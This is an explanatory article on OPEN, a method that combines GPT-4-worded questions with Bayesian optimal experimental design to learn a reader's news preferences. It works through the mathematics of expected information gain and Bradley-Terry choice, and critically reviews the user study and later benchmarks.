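# OPEN: Bayesian preference elicitation with questions worded by a language model

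## What OPEN does and the two methods it combines

OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language) is a method for learning what a person prefers by asking a few well-chosen questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, posted on 8 March 2024. They tested it on a task in which a program questions a new reader for five minutes and then predicts which of two news articles the reader would prefer. OPEN might ask, for example, whether the reader would prefer an article about science and cooking or one about sports and travel.

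OPEN combines a language model with a statistical model. The language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and interpret prose, proposes the topics and writes the questions. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4 for this. The statistical model keeps a running estimate of the reader's tastes and picks the comparison whose answer should improve that estimate most.

Preference elicitation is the task of learning what a person prefers by asking them questions. Market researchers and builders of recommendation systems worked on it for decades before language models existed. Handa and colleagues approach it from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Developers already train language models on records of which outputs people prefer, but the usual training methods assume those records have already been collected. OPEN addresses how to collect them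 with few questions.

### Why people cannot simply write their preferences down

The obvious alternative is to have the person write a paragraph about what they like and give it to the machine. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* examines why this goes wrong. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas posted the paper in October 2023 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. All four also worked on OPEN.

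People who describe their preferences in writing have to notice which features matter, say how much each one matters relative to the others, and anticipate unusual cases. A feature is any property of an option that may affect the choice, such as whether an article is about science. Most people describe their preferences badly. If someone writes that they enjoy tennis articles, a reader can't tell whether they follow professional tennis or want to improve their serve. One participant in the study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" a few minutes later.

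People also overestimate how fully they have described their preferences. Participants who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average, on a seven-point scale, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after judging some articles. For a moral question, the rating fell less, from 5.4 to 4.8.

### Questioning by a language model alone

As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model conducts the interview. They gave GPT-4 a short description of the domain and the transcript so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. After five minutes, they gave it the transcript and a new case, and asked for the probability that the person would say yes to that case. This is LM-only elicitation, where a prompted language model chooses and words the questions and there is no separate model of the person.

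GPT-4 asked in one of three ways. It invented an example for the person to judge (would you read this article on fusion cuisine?), or put a yes-or-no question (do you enjoy articles about health and wellness?), or asked something open-ended about hobbies and why they appeal. The three task domains were equally varied:

- In content recommendation, GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would want to read.
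- In moral reasoning, it had to predict in which of 28 situations the person thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- In email validation, it had to predict which of 54 strings the person would accept as a well-formed address.

The experiment had 388 participants, between 19 and 31 for each pairing of method and domain. For comparison, some participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the news domain, two other groups labelled example articles, which the program chose either at random or to cover many topics. Li and colleagues tracked minute by minute the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's real answers. They added up the improvement over time, so methods that improved the predictions early scored higher.

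Open-ended questions worked better than both written paragraphs and labelled examples in content recommendation. They worked better than written paragraphs in email validation and equally well in moral reasoning. In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person, though this may be noise. Participants found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring. Much of GATE's advantage was speed. On predictions made after the full five minutes, it generally still did better, but many of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

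A language model can run a useful interview, but Handa and colleagues object to how it picks the questions. They argue that prompting gives a designer little control over which information the model seeks, and that the questions it produces are often uninformative. An appendix to the GATE paper gives an example. Li and colleagues ran the same prompt on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the prompt explicitly told the model to favor breadth over depth. One user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the user begged to talk about running instead, it next asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

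A designer also can't easily see what the model has inferred from an answer. When Li and colleagues gave the old transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, its predictions in the email task got worse, apparently because it put too much weight on stray answers. They themselves suggested adding an explicit account of uncertainty.

These failures are from models of 2023 and 2024, and current models are far stronger. Somewhat later evidence points to similar failures. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, also from 2024, on the game of 20 Questions. Choosing questions by explicitly calculating their worth raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average over prompting alone.

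### Bayesian optimal experimental design

The statistician Dennis Lindley set out that calculation in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Bayesian optimal experimental design (BOED) builds on it to choose the experiment that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. An experiment here is anything with a design one can choose and an outcome one cannot foresee, so asking a person a question $q$ and getting an answer $y$ counts.

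The unknown quantity is θ. In OPEN, θ stands for the person's preference weights: numbers, one per feature, saying how strongly the feature attracts or repels them. BOED needs two ingredients. The prior, $p(\theta)$, gives a probability to each possible set of weights before the answer arrives. The likelihood, $p(y \mid q, \theta)$, gives the probability of each answer from a person who has those weights. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities after the answer:

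$$p(\theta \mid y, q) = \frac{p(y \mid q, \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y \mid q)}$$

To compare questions one also needs a measure of uncertainty, and Lindley took Shannon's entropy:

$$H[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

(For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum.) Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. The information gained from an answer is the fall in entropy over θ. Since nobody knows the answer before asking, BOED averages the fall over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The result is the expected information gain, or EIG:

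$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid q)}\big[H[\theta \mid y, q]\big]$$

In this form the sum is awkward. It calls for a new posterior for every answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of a posterior over many weights is hard to compute. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made use of a rearrangement. EIG is the mutual information between θ and the answer, and mutual information is symmetric: what the answer reveals about θ equals what θ would reveal about the answer. Hence

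$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[y \mid q] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid q, \theta]\big]$$

or, in words, H[answer] minus expected H[answer given θ]. With two possible answers, both terms are entropies of a coin toss. Houlsby and colleagues applied the rule to pairwise preferences, and it remains in use for them: *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) selects its questions by the same score.

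To illustrate the two terms, suppose a reader is either a science lover or a sports lover, with equal probability.

| Question | Science lover picks the first | Sports lover picks the first | H[answer] | Expected H[answer given θ] | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science or sports? | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Health or business? | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Travel or cooking? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

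The first form of EIG gives the same figure for the top row. If the reader picks science, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are the science lover from 50% to 90%, and entropy over θ falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If they pick sports, that probability falls to 10%, and entropy falls by the same amount.

The bottom row shows why the second term is needed. The answer to "travel or cooking?" is as uncertain as an answer can be, but it gives no information about θ. Both readers are indifferent and choose as if by tossing a coin, so the answer would be just as uncertain to someone who already knew which reader this was. Either answer is equally likely from either reader, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged.

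Choudhury and colleagues give another example, with illustrative numbers, from a game of 20 Questions in which the player is trying to identify a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97, which drops to 0.17 once the celebrity is known, for a gain of 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89, but knowing the celebrity hardly helps to predict it, because most celebrities' views on death metal are unknown. The second term is therefore 0.88 and the gain only 0.01. In their tests on film preferences, a version that dropped the second term and chose questions only by the uncertainty of the answer did no better than plain prompting.

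BOED normally works one question at a time. It asks the question with the highest EIG, updates the posterior, and uses it to recompute EIG. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that this greedy rule can come close to the best. A more serious limit is that EIG is computed from a model. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write in their review, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, that the method works only as well as its model matches the process that produces the data, and that a rule of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

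### From preference weights to choices

OPEN therefore needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for any set of preference weights. Handa and colleagues use a standard one. A function φ describes each option $x$ as a list of feature values, for instance 1 if an article is about science and 0 if it is not. The value of the option to the person is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its weight:

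$$\theta \cdot \phi(x) = \theta_1 \phi_1(x) + \theta_2 \phi_2(x) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(x)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference in value between two options into the probability of choosing one of them:

$$p(\text{choose } x_a \text{ over } x_b \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x_a) - \theta \cdot \phi(x_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

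Suppose a reader has weights of 1.4 for science, 0.3 for cooking, −0.9 for sports and 0.4 for travel. An article about science and cooking is worth 1.7 to this reader, and one about sports and travel is worth −0.5. The difference is 2.2, and σ(2.2) is about 0.90, so the reader picks the science and cooking article about 90% of the time. If two articles have equal value, the reader picks each 50% of the time. Because the model allows for people sometimes answering against their own taste, a single odd answer shifts the posterior without overturning it.

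A ranking of topics would not be enough, because the probability of choosing an article depends on the sizes of the weights as well as their order. If the weight on cooking were −1.3 and the weight on sports −1.4, the order would still be science, travel, cooking, sports. But the first article would be worth only 0.1 and the second −1.0, and the probability of choosing the first would fall to 75%.

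Before BOED can compare two questions, someone must define φ by choosing the features that matter, such as science, cooking, sports and travel, and finding a way to score any article on each. Handa and colleagues observe that earlier Bayesian methods had mostly dealt with simple, highly structured data, where the features are already defined. News articles and moral dilemmas have no such predefined features. BOED also selects a pair of lists of ones and zeros, which someone has to turn into a question that a newspaper reader can answer.

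OPEN gives those jobs to a language model, which does them well. GPT-4 lists the features, puts the chosen comparison into ordinary language, and later scores real articles on each feature so that the program can make predictions about them. The Bayesian model holds the probabilities over θ, selects the comparison with the highest EIG, updates on the reply, and predicts what the person will choose. Handa and colleagues say that any preference-learning method that tracks uncertainty could replace BOED and use the same language interface.

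## How OPEN chooses a question and learns from the answer

OPEN works in six steps. It lists the features and sets the prior before the person answers anything. It then chooses a comparison, words it as a question and learns from the answer, repeating these three steps until the conversation ends. It can make predictions after any answer.

| Step | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the features | GPT-4 | A description of the domain | Ten features, ranked |
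| 2. Set the prior | Bayesian model | The ranking | Probabilities over the preference weights θ |
| 3. Choose a comparison | Bayesian model | The current probabilities over θ | Two features against two others |
| 4. Word the question | GPT-4 | The chosen comparison | A question with two example articles |
| 5. Learn from the answer | Bayesian model | The option the person picked | New probabilities over θ |
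| 6. Predict | Both | Two real articles | The one the person probably prefers |

### From a list of topics to a prior

In the first step, OPEN prompts GPT-4 for ten topics that may affect which article a user chooses to read. The instructions are to aim for breadth rather than depth and to leave out topics on which the user's preference would be obvious. The ten topics in a screenshot from the study are, in order, politics, technology, health, business, sports, the arts, travel, food, science and education. Each is paired with a related subject, as in "Arts and Culture".

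GPT-4 ranks the topics in the same reply, and the program turns the ranking into a prior. Each weight gets a normal distribution centred on zero, so at the start OPEN considers a liking for a topic and a dislike of it equally likely. The ranking only affects how widely the guesses spread:

$$\theta_i \sim w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad w_i = 1.2 - 0.12\,i$$

Here $i$ is the topic's place in the ranking, and σ is a base spread shared by all topics. The paper does not report the value of σ. (This σ is unrelated to the function σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry model.) Handa and colleagues reason that the features that matter most to people's decisions should get the most varied guesses.

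The paper does not specify whether $i$ starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, $w_i$ runs from 1.2 down to 0.12, and the tenth topic has a tenth of the spread of the first. If it starts at 1, $w_i$ runs from 1.08 down to 0. Every guess at the tenth weight would then be zero, and no answer could change it, so OPEN could not distinguish a reader who cared only about the tenth topic from one with no preferences.

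The paper describes a ranking by importance, but OPEN prompts GPT-4 to order the topics "from the most to least likely of interest". A topic that almost everyone enjoys would rank near the top, although asking about it would reveal little. A wide prior makes sense for topics on which readers differ, but OPEN never asks GPT-4 to identify those topics.

### Choosing the comparison

Each option in a question combines two of the ten features, which gives 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. That is few enough for the program to calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of every pair and ask about the pair with the highest EIG. After preliminary tests, Handa and colleagues chose ten features, with two per option, as the best balance between how much a question reveals and how much effort it takes to answer.

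With ten weights, EIG is too hard to calculate exactly, so OPEN uses a particle filter, a method that represents a probability distribution by a large sample of guesses. Each guess, which the paper calls a persona, is a complete set of ten weights describing one possible reader. For any question, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that each persona would pick the first option. Averaging over the personas then gives both entropies that make up EIG. The paper does not report how many personas OPEN used.

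To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are four topics and four equally likely personas, each with a weight of 2 on one topic and 0 on the others. The table gives the probability that each persona picks "science and sports" over "cooking and travel", and over "science and cooking".

| Persona | Against cooking and travel | Against science and cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Science lover | 88% | 50% |
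| Sports lover | 88% | 88% |
| Cooking lover | 12% | 12% |
| Travel lover | 12% | 50% |
| EIG | 0.473 bits | 0.236 bits |

For each question, the two answers are equally likely in advance, so H[answer] is 1 bit in each column. The questions differ in how much uncertainty about the answer would remain if the persona were known. When the alternative is cooking and travel, every persona has a clear favorite, and the remaining entropy is 0.527 bits. When the alternative is science and cooking, the science lover likes both options equally and the travel lover likes neither. These two personas answer at random, so their answers provide no information, and the question yields exactly half as much information as the first.

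When both options contain the same topic, that topic cancels out and the question compares only the other two. This happens in 360 of the 990 pairs, including the one in the example. There, OPEN gains no information by putting two features in each option, since a plain "sports or cooking?" would also bring 0.236 bits.

With OPEN's actual prior, one can work out the first question without running the program. Let $D$ be the difference in value between the two options. If they share no topic, $D$ is a sum of four independent normal weights, two of them with a minus sign. It is therefore normal with mean zero, and its variance is the sum of the four variances:

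$$D \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2\,(w_a^2 + w_b^2 + w_c^2 + w_d^2)$$

Because $D$ is as likely to be positive as negative, H[answer] is 1 bit whichever topics the question contains. Only the entropy that remains once θ is known varies between questions. It is high when $D$ is close to zero, because the person is nearly indifferent, and low when $D$ is far from zero. A larger $s$ makes values of $D$ far from zero more common, so EIG rises with $s$. The best question therefore uses the four topics at the top of the ranking, which have the largest variances.

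So the first question compares GPT-4's four top-ranked topics for every reader, although chance variation in the sample of personas can occasionally bring in a lower-ranked one. The three ways of splitting the four topics into two pairs are exactly tied, and only the same chance variation can break the tie. If the screenshot lists the topics in GPT-4's order, the first question would split politics, technology, health and business into two pairs.

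Market researchers reached a similar result for conjoint analysis, in which they ask consumers to choose between products to estimate how much each attribute is worth to them. In *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Sauré and Vielma studied almost the same setting, with options made of ones and zeros, a normal prior and the same rule for choices. They measured uncertainty by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. They proved that the expected uncertainty after a question depends only on the mean and variance of the difference in value between the options. A good question has options with about the same expected value but a very uncertain difference in value. At the start, the expected difference is zero for every pair of options in OPEN, so only the variance makes one question better than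 another.

### Wording the question

The chosen comparison is a pair of lists of ones and zeros. According to the paper, GPT-4 turns them into a question and invents two articles to illustrate the options. In the printed prompt, however, the program has already made the question by inserting the topic names into a fixed sentence that begins "Would you prefer". GPT-4 writes only the two articles, each with a title and a one-sentence description. The reader sees the articles beside the options and picks A or B.

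The examples make the question easier to picture, but they can lead OPEN to a wrong inference. Suppose the comparison is science and sports against cooking and travel, and GPT-4 offers an article on how sprinters' muscles recover and another on street food in Hanoi. A reader may choose the Hanoi article because they are planning a trip to Vietnam, or because it has the better headline. Either way, OPEN counts the choice as evidence of a taste for cooking and travel.

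An article about street food in Hanoi is also partly about culture, but OPEN learns from the original ones and zeros, which mark neither option as related to arts and culture. The program could instead score the invented articles on all ten topics, as it does with real ones. Those scores would reflect the cultural side of the Hanoi article, but not the appeal of its headline.

### Learning from the answer

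When the answer arrives, OPEN scales each persona's probability in proportion to how likely that persona was to give that answer. In the example with four personas, if the reader chooses science and sports over cooking and travel, the science lover and the sports lover each rise from 25% to 44%, and the other two each fall to 6%. Entropy over the personas drops by 0.473 bits, from 2 to about 1.53, which equals the question's EIG.

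Asking the same question again would now yield only 0.214 bits, because OPEN can already guess the answer with 79% confidence. "Science and cooking, or sports and travel?" would yield the full 0.473 bits, because it separates the two personas that are still likely. If the reader picks science and cooking, the probability of the science lover rises to 78%, with sports and cooking at 10% each and travel down to 1%.

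A well-known weakness of this procedure is that after many answers, a few personas have nearly all the probability and the rest of the sample contributes almost nothing. OPEN avoids this by fitting a Gaussian (normal) distribution to the reweighted personas after every answer and drawing a new set from it. The new personas cluster around the weights that fit the answers so far, and they all start with equal probability.

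The formula for this in the paper's appendix cannot be what the authors meant. With $w_i$ now standing for the probability of persona $i$, and $N$ for the number of personas, it reads:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{N}$$

The personas themselves do not appear in it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, μ would always be $1/N$, whatever the reader had answered, and OPEN would learn nothing. The formula for the spread has the same fault. In a Gaussian particle filter, as *Likelihood Consensus and Its Application to Distributed Particle Filtering* (2011) describes it, the mean and the covariance both come from the weighted particles. With $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the weights that make up persona $i$, the mean would be:

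$$\mu = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{p}_i$$

This is probably a mistake in the write-up rather than in the program, because the main text says that the fit involves the personas. Checking the code would settle this, but the paper says only that the code will be released and gives no link.

Another problem is that the appendix fits a standard deviation, not a covariance matrix. If the program does the same, it fits each topic's weight separately and discards the correlations that every answer creates between them. After the reader has chosen science and sports, the answer indicates that they like one or the other, but not which. Learning that they like science would then make it less likely that they like sports. In the example, the correlation between the two weights is −0.79. Personas drawn from separate distributions would include many who love both topics and many who care for neither.

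Keeping or dropping the correlations affects the choice of the next question. With a fitted Gaussian that keeps them, "science and cooking, or sports and travel?" has an EIG of about 0.33 bits, against 0.15 for repeating the old question. Without the correlations, the figures are about 0.25 and 0.20. The better question still scores higher, but by much less, and OPEN would be more likely to ask about things it has already learned. Keeping the correlations takes little computation. Sauré and Vielma update a full covariance matrix after every answer, and they show that this requires only one-dimensional integrals, however many features there are.

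### Predicting choices between real articles

To predict a choice between two real articles, OPEN first has GPT-4 read the headline and opening lines of each article and assign it a value for each of the ten features. OPEN then computes the probability that each persona would choose the first article, averages these probabilities, and predicts the more likely choice.

After both answers in the example, OPEN predicts which of two articles the reader would choose. One, on a new telescope, scores 0.8 for science and 0 for everything else. The other, on eating in Lisbon, scores 1 for cooking and 0.5 for travel. The science lover would choose the telescope article 83% of the time, the sports lover 50%, the travel lover 27% and the cooking lover 12%. The average, weighted by how likely each persona is, is 71%, so OPEN predicts that the reader would choose the telescope article.

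The article scores do not depend on the reader, so GPT-4 could produce them once for all readers. After that, a prediction takes only a little arithmetic, which Handa and colleagues say requires orders of magnitude less computation than asking a language model. A designer can also look up OPEN's estimate of a reader's taste for science and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Do rankings make good priors?

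A later paper, *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026), borrowed the idea of building a prior from a ranking and compared it with two alternatives. It applied the idea to choosing a home, where people see few options before they commit. The main test used listings from Madrid with 12 features, such as price, floor area and distance to the metro. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, simulated the users by playing a student, a parent, a young professional and someone who hates noise.

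The system starts from a set of weights and uses them to answer five randomly chosen comparisons on the user's behalf. It then asks the simulated user to make 25 comparisons. The starting weights came from one of three sources. The language model could rank the features by importance, and the program then drew random weights that were larger, on average, for higher-ranked features. The language model could also state the weights directly, or the program could use one set that the researchers had written by hand for all users.

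The table shows how often the system put two homes in the right order at the end, with 95% confidence intervals. Guessing would score about 0.5. The middle column shows results for the Madrid test repeated with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the last shows results for a smaller set of rental listings from Munich.

| Starting weights | Madrid | Madrid, gpt-oss-120b | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
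| Drawn from the model's ranking | 0.613 ± 0.024 | 0.573 ± 0.026 | 0.569 ± 0.037 |
| Stated by the model | 0.488 ± 0.024 | 0.558 ± 0.031 | 0.476 ± 0.053 |
| Fixed, written by hand | 0.605 ± 0.024 | 0.565 ± 0.026 | 0.492 ± 0.221 |

In the main test, the ranking did much better than the stated weights, which did no better than guessing. Eichelbeck and colleagues think the stated weights were wrong and too confident, and that the system never recovered from them. The result supports OPEN's decision to ask GPT-4 for an order and leave the numbers to the statistical model. But with gpt-oss-120b, the ranking's advantage shrank to 0.015, well within the margin of error.

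The hand-written weights matter more for judging the idea. They scored 0.605, practically the same as the ranking, although they weren't tailored to individual users. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that the weights happened to suit most of the four simulated users, since hardly anyone wants to pay more, and would do worse with a wider range of people. Even if that is right, the test doesn't show that the ranking added anything. The comparison even favored the ranking somewhat, because those runs also had price and size limits that the language model had set for each user, while the runs with hand-written weights had only the limits of the whole dataset.

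The ranking also doesn't indicate whether more of a feature is better or worse. The hand-written weights do, with −0.30 on price and 0.20 on floor area. As in OPEN, the random weights are centred on zero, so even when price is ranked first, expensive homes are as likely as cheap ones to win the five comparisons that the system answers for itself. A prior centred on zero is easier to defend for news topics, where some people like what others dislike.

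OPEN's ranking is also based on less information about the user than the ranking in this test. Eichelbeck and colleagues designed their system to interview each user before ranking the features, though in the simulations the language model read a description of the user instead. GPT-4 is told only that the task is about online articles when it ranks OPEN's topics, so every reader starts from the same prior. A direct test would compare OPEN with GPT-4's ranking, with a shuffled ranking and with equal spread on all ten topics. Handa and colleagues did not include this comparison in their user study.

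## The user study against questioning by a language model alone

Handa and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the two New York Times articles in each of 15 pairs, seeing only the headlines and opening lines. The researchers collected the 30 articles by hand, on subjects from what to cook this week to the fighting in Myanmar, and paired them at random. Every participant judged the same pairs.

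The study compared six combinations of questioner and predictor. The predictor was either OPEN's Bayesian model or GPT-4, which read the conversation and predicted which article the user would prefer. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, so it picked the most probable next word instead of sampling.

| Questions | Predictor | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by OPEN | OPEN | 44 |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN | GPT-4 | 44 |
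| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | OPEN | 48 |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, shown as lists of ones and zeros | OPEN | 39 |
| Open-ended questions written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 |

The open-ended questions follow the GATE method that had worked best for news. OPEN can't make predictions from the answers because its Bradley–Terry model only covers choices between two options.

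### Scoring improvement over time

The study's score is time-integrated delta accuracy (TIDA). After each answer, the researchers measured the share of the 15 pairs that the predictor got right, and subtracted the share it had got right before the first answer. TIDA adds up this improvement over the length $T$ of the conversation:

$$\text{TIDA} = \int_0^T \big(\text{accuracy}(t) - \text{accuracy}(0)\big)\, dt$$

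To illustrate, here are three invented systems, with the number of pairs each gets right and time measured in minutes.

| System | Start | From minute 1 | From minute 3 | From minute 4 to 5 | TIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 0.20 |
| C | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.27 |

System A is 2/15 above its starting accuracy for two minutes and 3/15 above it for another two, which gives it a TIDA score of 0.67. System B reaches the same final accuracy later, so it scores much lower. System C is more accurate than A throughout but has less than half of A's score, because TIDA measures only improvement over the starting accuracy.

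Measuring improvement from each method's starting accuracy could have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. OPEN's prior is centred on zero, so its predictions before the first answer are at chance. GPT-4 may already predict better than chance which of two headlines most people would rather read, in which case it would start higher and have less room to improve. Handa and colleagues don't report starting accuracies, so the size of this effect is unknown. It matters most when OPEN and GPT-4 are compared as predictors.

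Subtracting the starting accuracy of a random guesser also adds noise. With 15 pairs, that accuracy varies from user to user with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Averaging over 44 users reduces this to about 2 points.

### OPEN against the alternatives

OPEN scored highest when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. The score fell when OPEN still chose the questions but GPT-4 made the predictions. Both combinations have 44 users, so Handa and colleagues probably scored one set of conversations twice. If so, differences between participants can't explain the gap. They conclude that language models are still poor at learning preferences from examples in a prompt. But they told GPT-4 to give a guess and a probability with "no other words or explanation", so it couldn't work through the user's answers in writing first.

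OPEN also did better than GPT-4 at choosing pairs, with OPEN making the predictions in both cases. Handa and colleagues credit the explicit tracking of uncertainty. GPT-4's instructions may also have contributed, because they told it to ask about different aspects of the user's preferences from those in earlier questions. If a reader has picked science over sports and cooking over travel, comparing science with cooking would be useful next, but the instructions discouraged this. One participant complained that "they should have been comparing my previous choices together as well".

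The study had no condition with random pairs, so it doesn't show how much of OPEN's advantage comes from choosing questions by EIG. Random pairs in the same format might have done nearly as well. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, ran that comparison on a similar problem. Their simulated users had hidden weights on eight attributes of films and answered ten questions about which of two films they preferred. A Bayesian program then recommended one of 40 other films. Its recommendations were better when it chose questions by EIG than when it chose them at random.

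Asking the question with the least predictable answer worked about as well as choosing questions by EIG, probably because these simulated users never choose against their own taste. When answers contain no errors, the second term of EIG is zero, so EIG measures only the uncertainty of the answer. Human readers are less consistent, so the benefit of EIG in OPEN's setting could be larger or smaller.

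OPEN's predictions became much worse when participants saw the raw lists of ones and zeros with a description of each feature. One participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused". Handa and colleagues take this as evidence that a language model has to put the questions into words. The comparison supports the weaker claim that people need words, and OPEN's fixed "Would you prefer" sentence provides words without further writing by GPT-4. A condition that used this sentence without the articles GPT-4 invented would have shown what GPT-4's writing adds.

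GPT-4's open-ended questions produced the result least favorable to OPEN. With GPT-4 as the predictor, they did far better than pairwise questions, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the pairs. They still scored below the full OPEN system, but that comparison changes both the questioner and the predictor. Free-form answers probably contain more information than a choice between A and B, and OPEN probably makes up for this by using its answers better. Handa and colleagues suggest combining open-ended questions with OPEN's predictions.

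These results come from one domain, news articles, and one set of 15 pairs. News articles sort easily into topics, which suits a model that adds up topic weights. The researchers did not repeat GATE's tests on moral judgements or email addresses. The error bars show variation between users but not between articles. If GPT-4 misjudged how much an article was about science, the mistake affected OPEN's predictions for every participant.

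### Rankings, comments and effort

Participants also dragged the ten topics into order of importance. Handa and colleagues turned each person's ranking into weights that fell linearly or exponentially down the list, and used them to predict that person's 15 choices. OPEN's learned weights predicted the choices better. Keeping only the order of OPEN's weights, not their sizes, also lowered accuracy.

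Handa and colleagues infer that people's own rankings are a poor guide to their preferences, and that written instructions to an AI system may have the same weakness. But participants ranked by importance and had no way to mark a dislike. Someone who avoids politics might put it first, because it strongly affects what they read, or last, because they don't want it. Written instructions could easily state the dislike.

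Some participants commented that the open-ended questions were repetitive. One wrote that the chatbot missed much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another wrote that it kept asking the same question. The transcripts confirm these complaints. Participants who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions at first felt that the questions had covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles. The GATE study had found the same overconfidence in people who wrote paragraphs.

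Participants reported similar mental effort for all methods. Handa and colleagues conclude that OPEN's questions are no harder to answer than the others. But each participant tried only one method, so the ratings may not be sensitive enough to show a difference. Even the group that had to decode ones and zeros reported similar effort.

### Newer language models

Several later studies test whether language models can learn preferences from a person's choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had models recommend flights to 624 simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After every round, the researchers tested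 the model on 100 new sets of flights.

An exact Bayesian program, the Bayesian Assistant, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds, the same as the Bayesian Assistant after one. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

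The pattern changed when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people. The language models did well after one round, because most people want cheap flights and a model can predict that without learning anything about the individual, but they did not improve after that. A predictor whose accuracy starts high and stays the same has a TIDA of zero, so the worry about GPT-4's head start in OPEN's study is realistic.

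A variation tested by Qiu and colleagues supports OPEN's division of labour. They asked the models to rate the user's preferences, for example how much price matters on a scale of 1 to 5, and had a separate program calculate the recommendation from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly.

None of those models were trained to reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models failed to update probabilities accurately without reasoning, but that modern models using it came close to the exact posterior in 20 Questions, regardless of how many answers they had received. So Handa and colleagues' conclusion about prediction is too broad for today's models, and part of GPT-4's deficit may come from the prompt that made it answer at once. But 20 Questions has a definite hidden object, whereas readers' tastes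 are a matter of degree and their choices are sometimes inconsistent.

Tests closer to human preferences are less encouraging. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on evidence that arrived over many turns. Larger models were better at recognising what type of user they faced, but their stated probabilities still poorly matched what the evidence warranted. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, eleven models predicted people's preference rankings. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did best, putting 64.6% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with people's own. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and the benchmark didn't let them ask the person anything.

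The evidence on asking questions is older. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models up to five turns to question a simulated user before solving a problem in a field such as mathematics, medicine or social reasoning. The users had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. On the study's scale, 0 means the answer fits the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it fits as well as an answer from a model that knew the preferences from the start.

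Of the 210 combinations of model and task, 61 (29%) had a negative average score, meaning that asking questions made the answers fit worse. The best combination scored only 40. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had positive scores on all ten tasks.

Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because when Li, Bose and colleagues fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved the fit in social reasoning but worsened it in mathematics and science.

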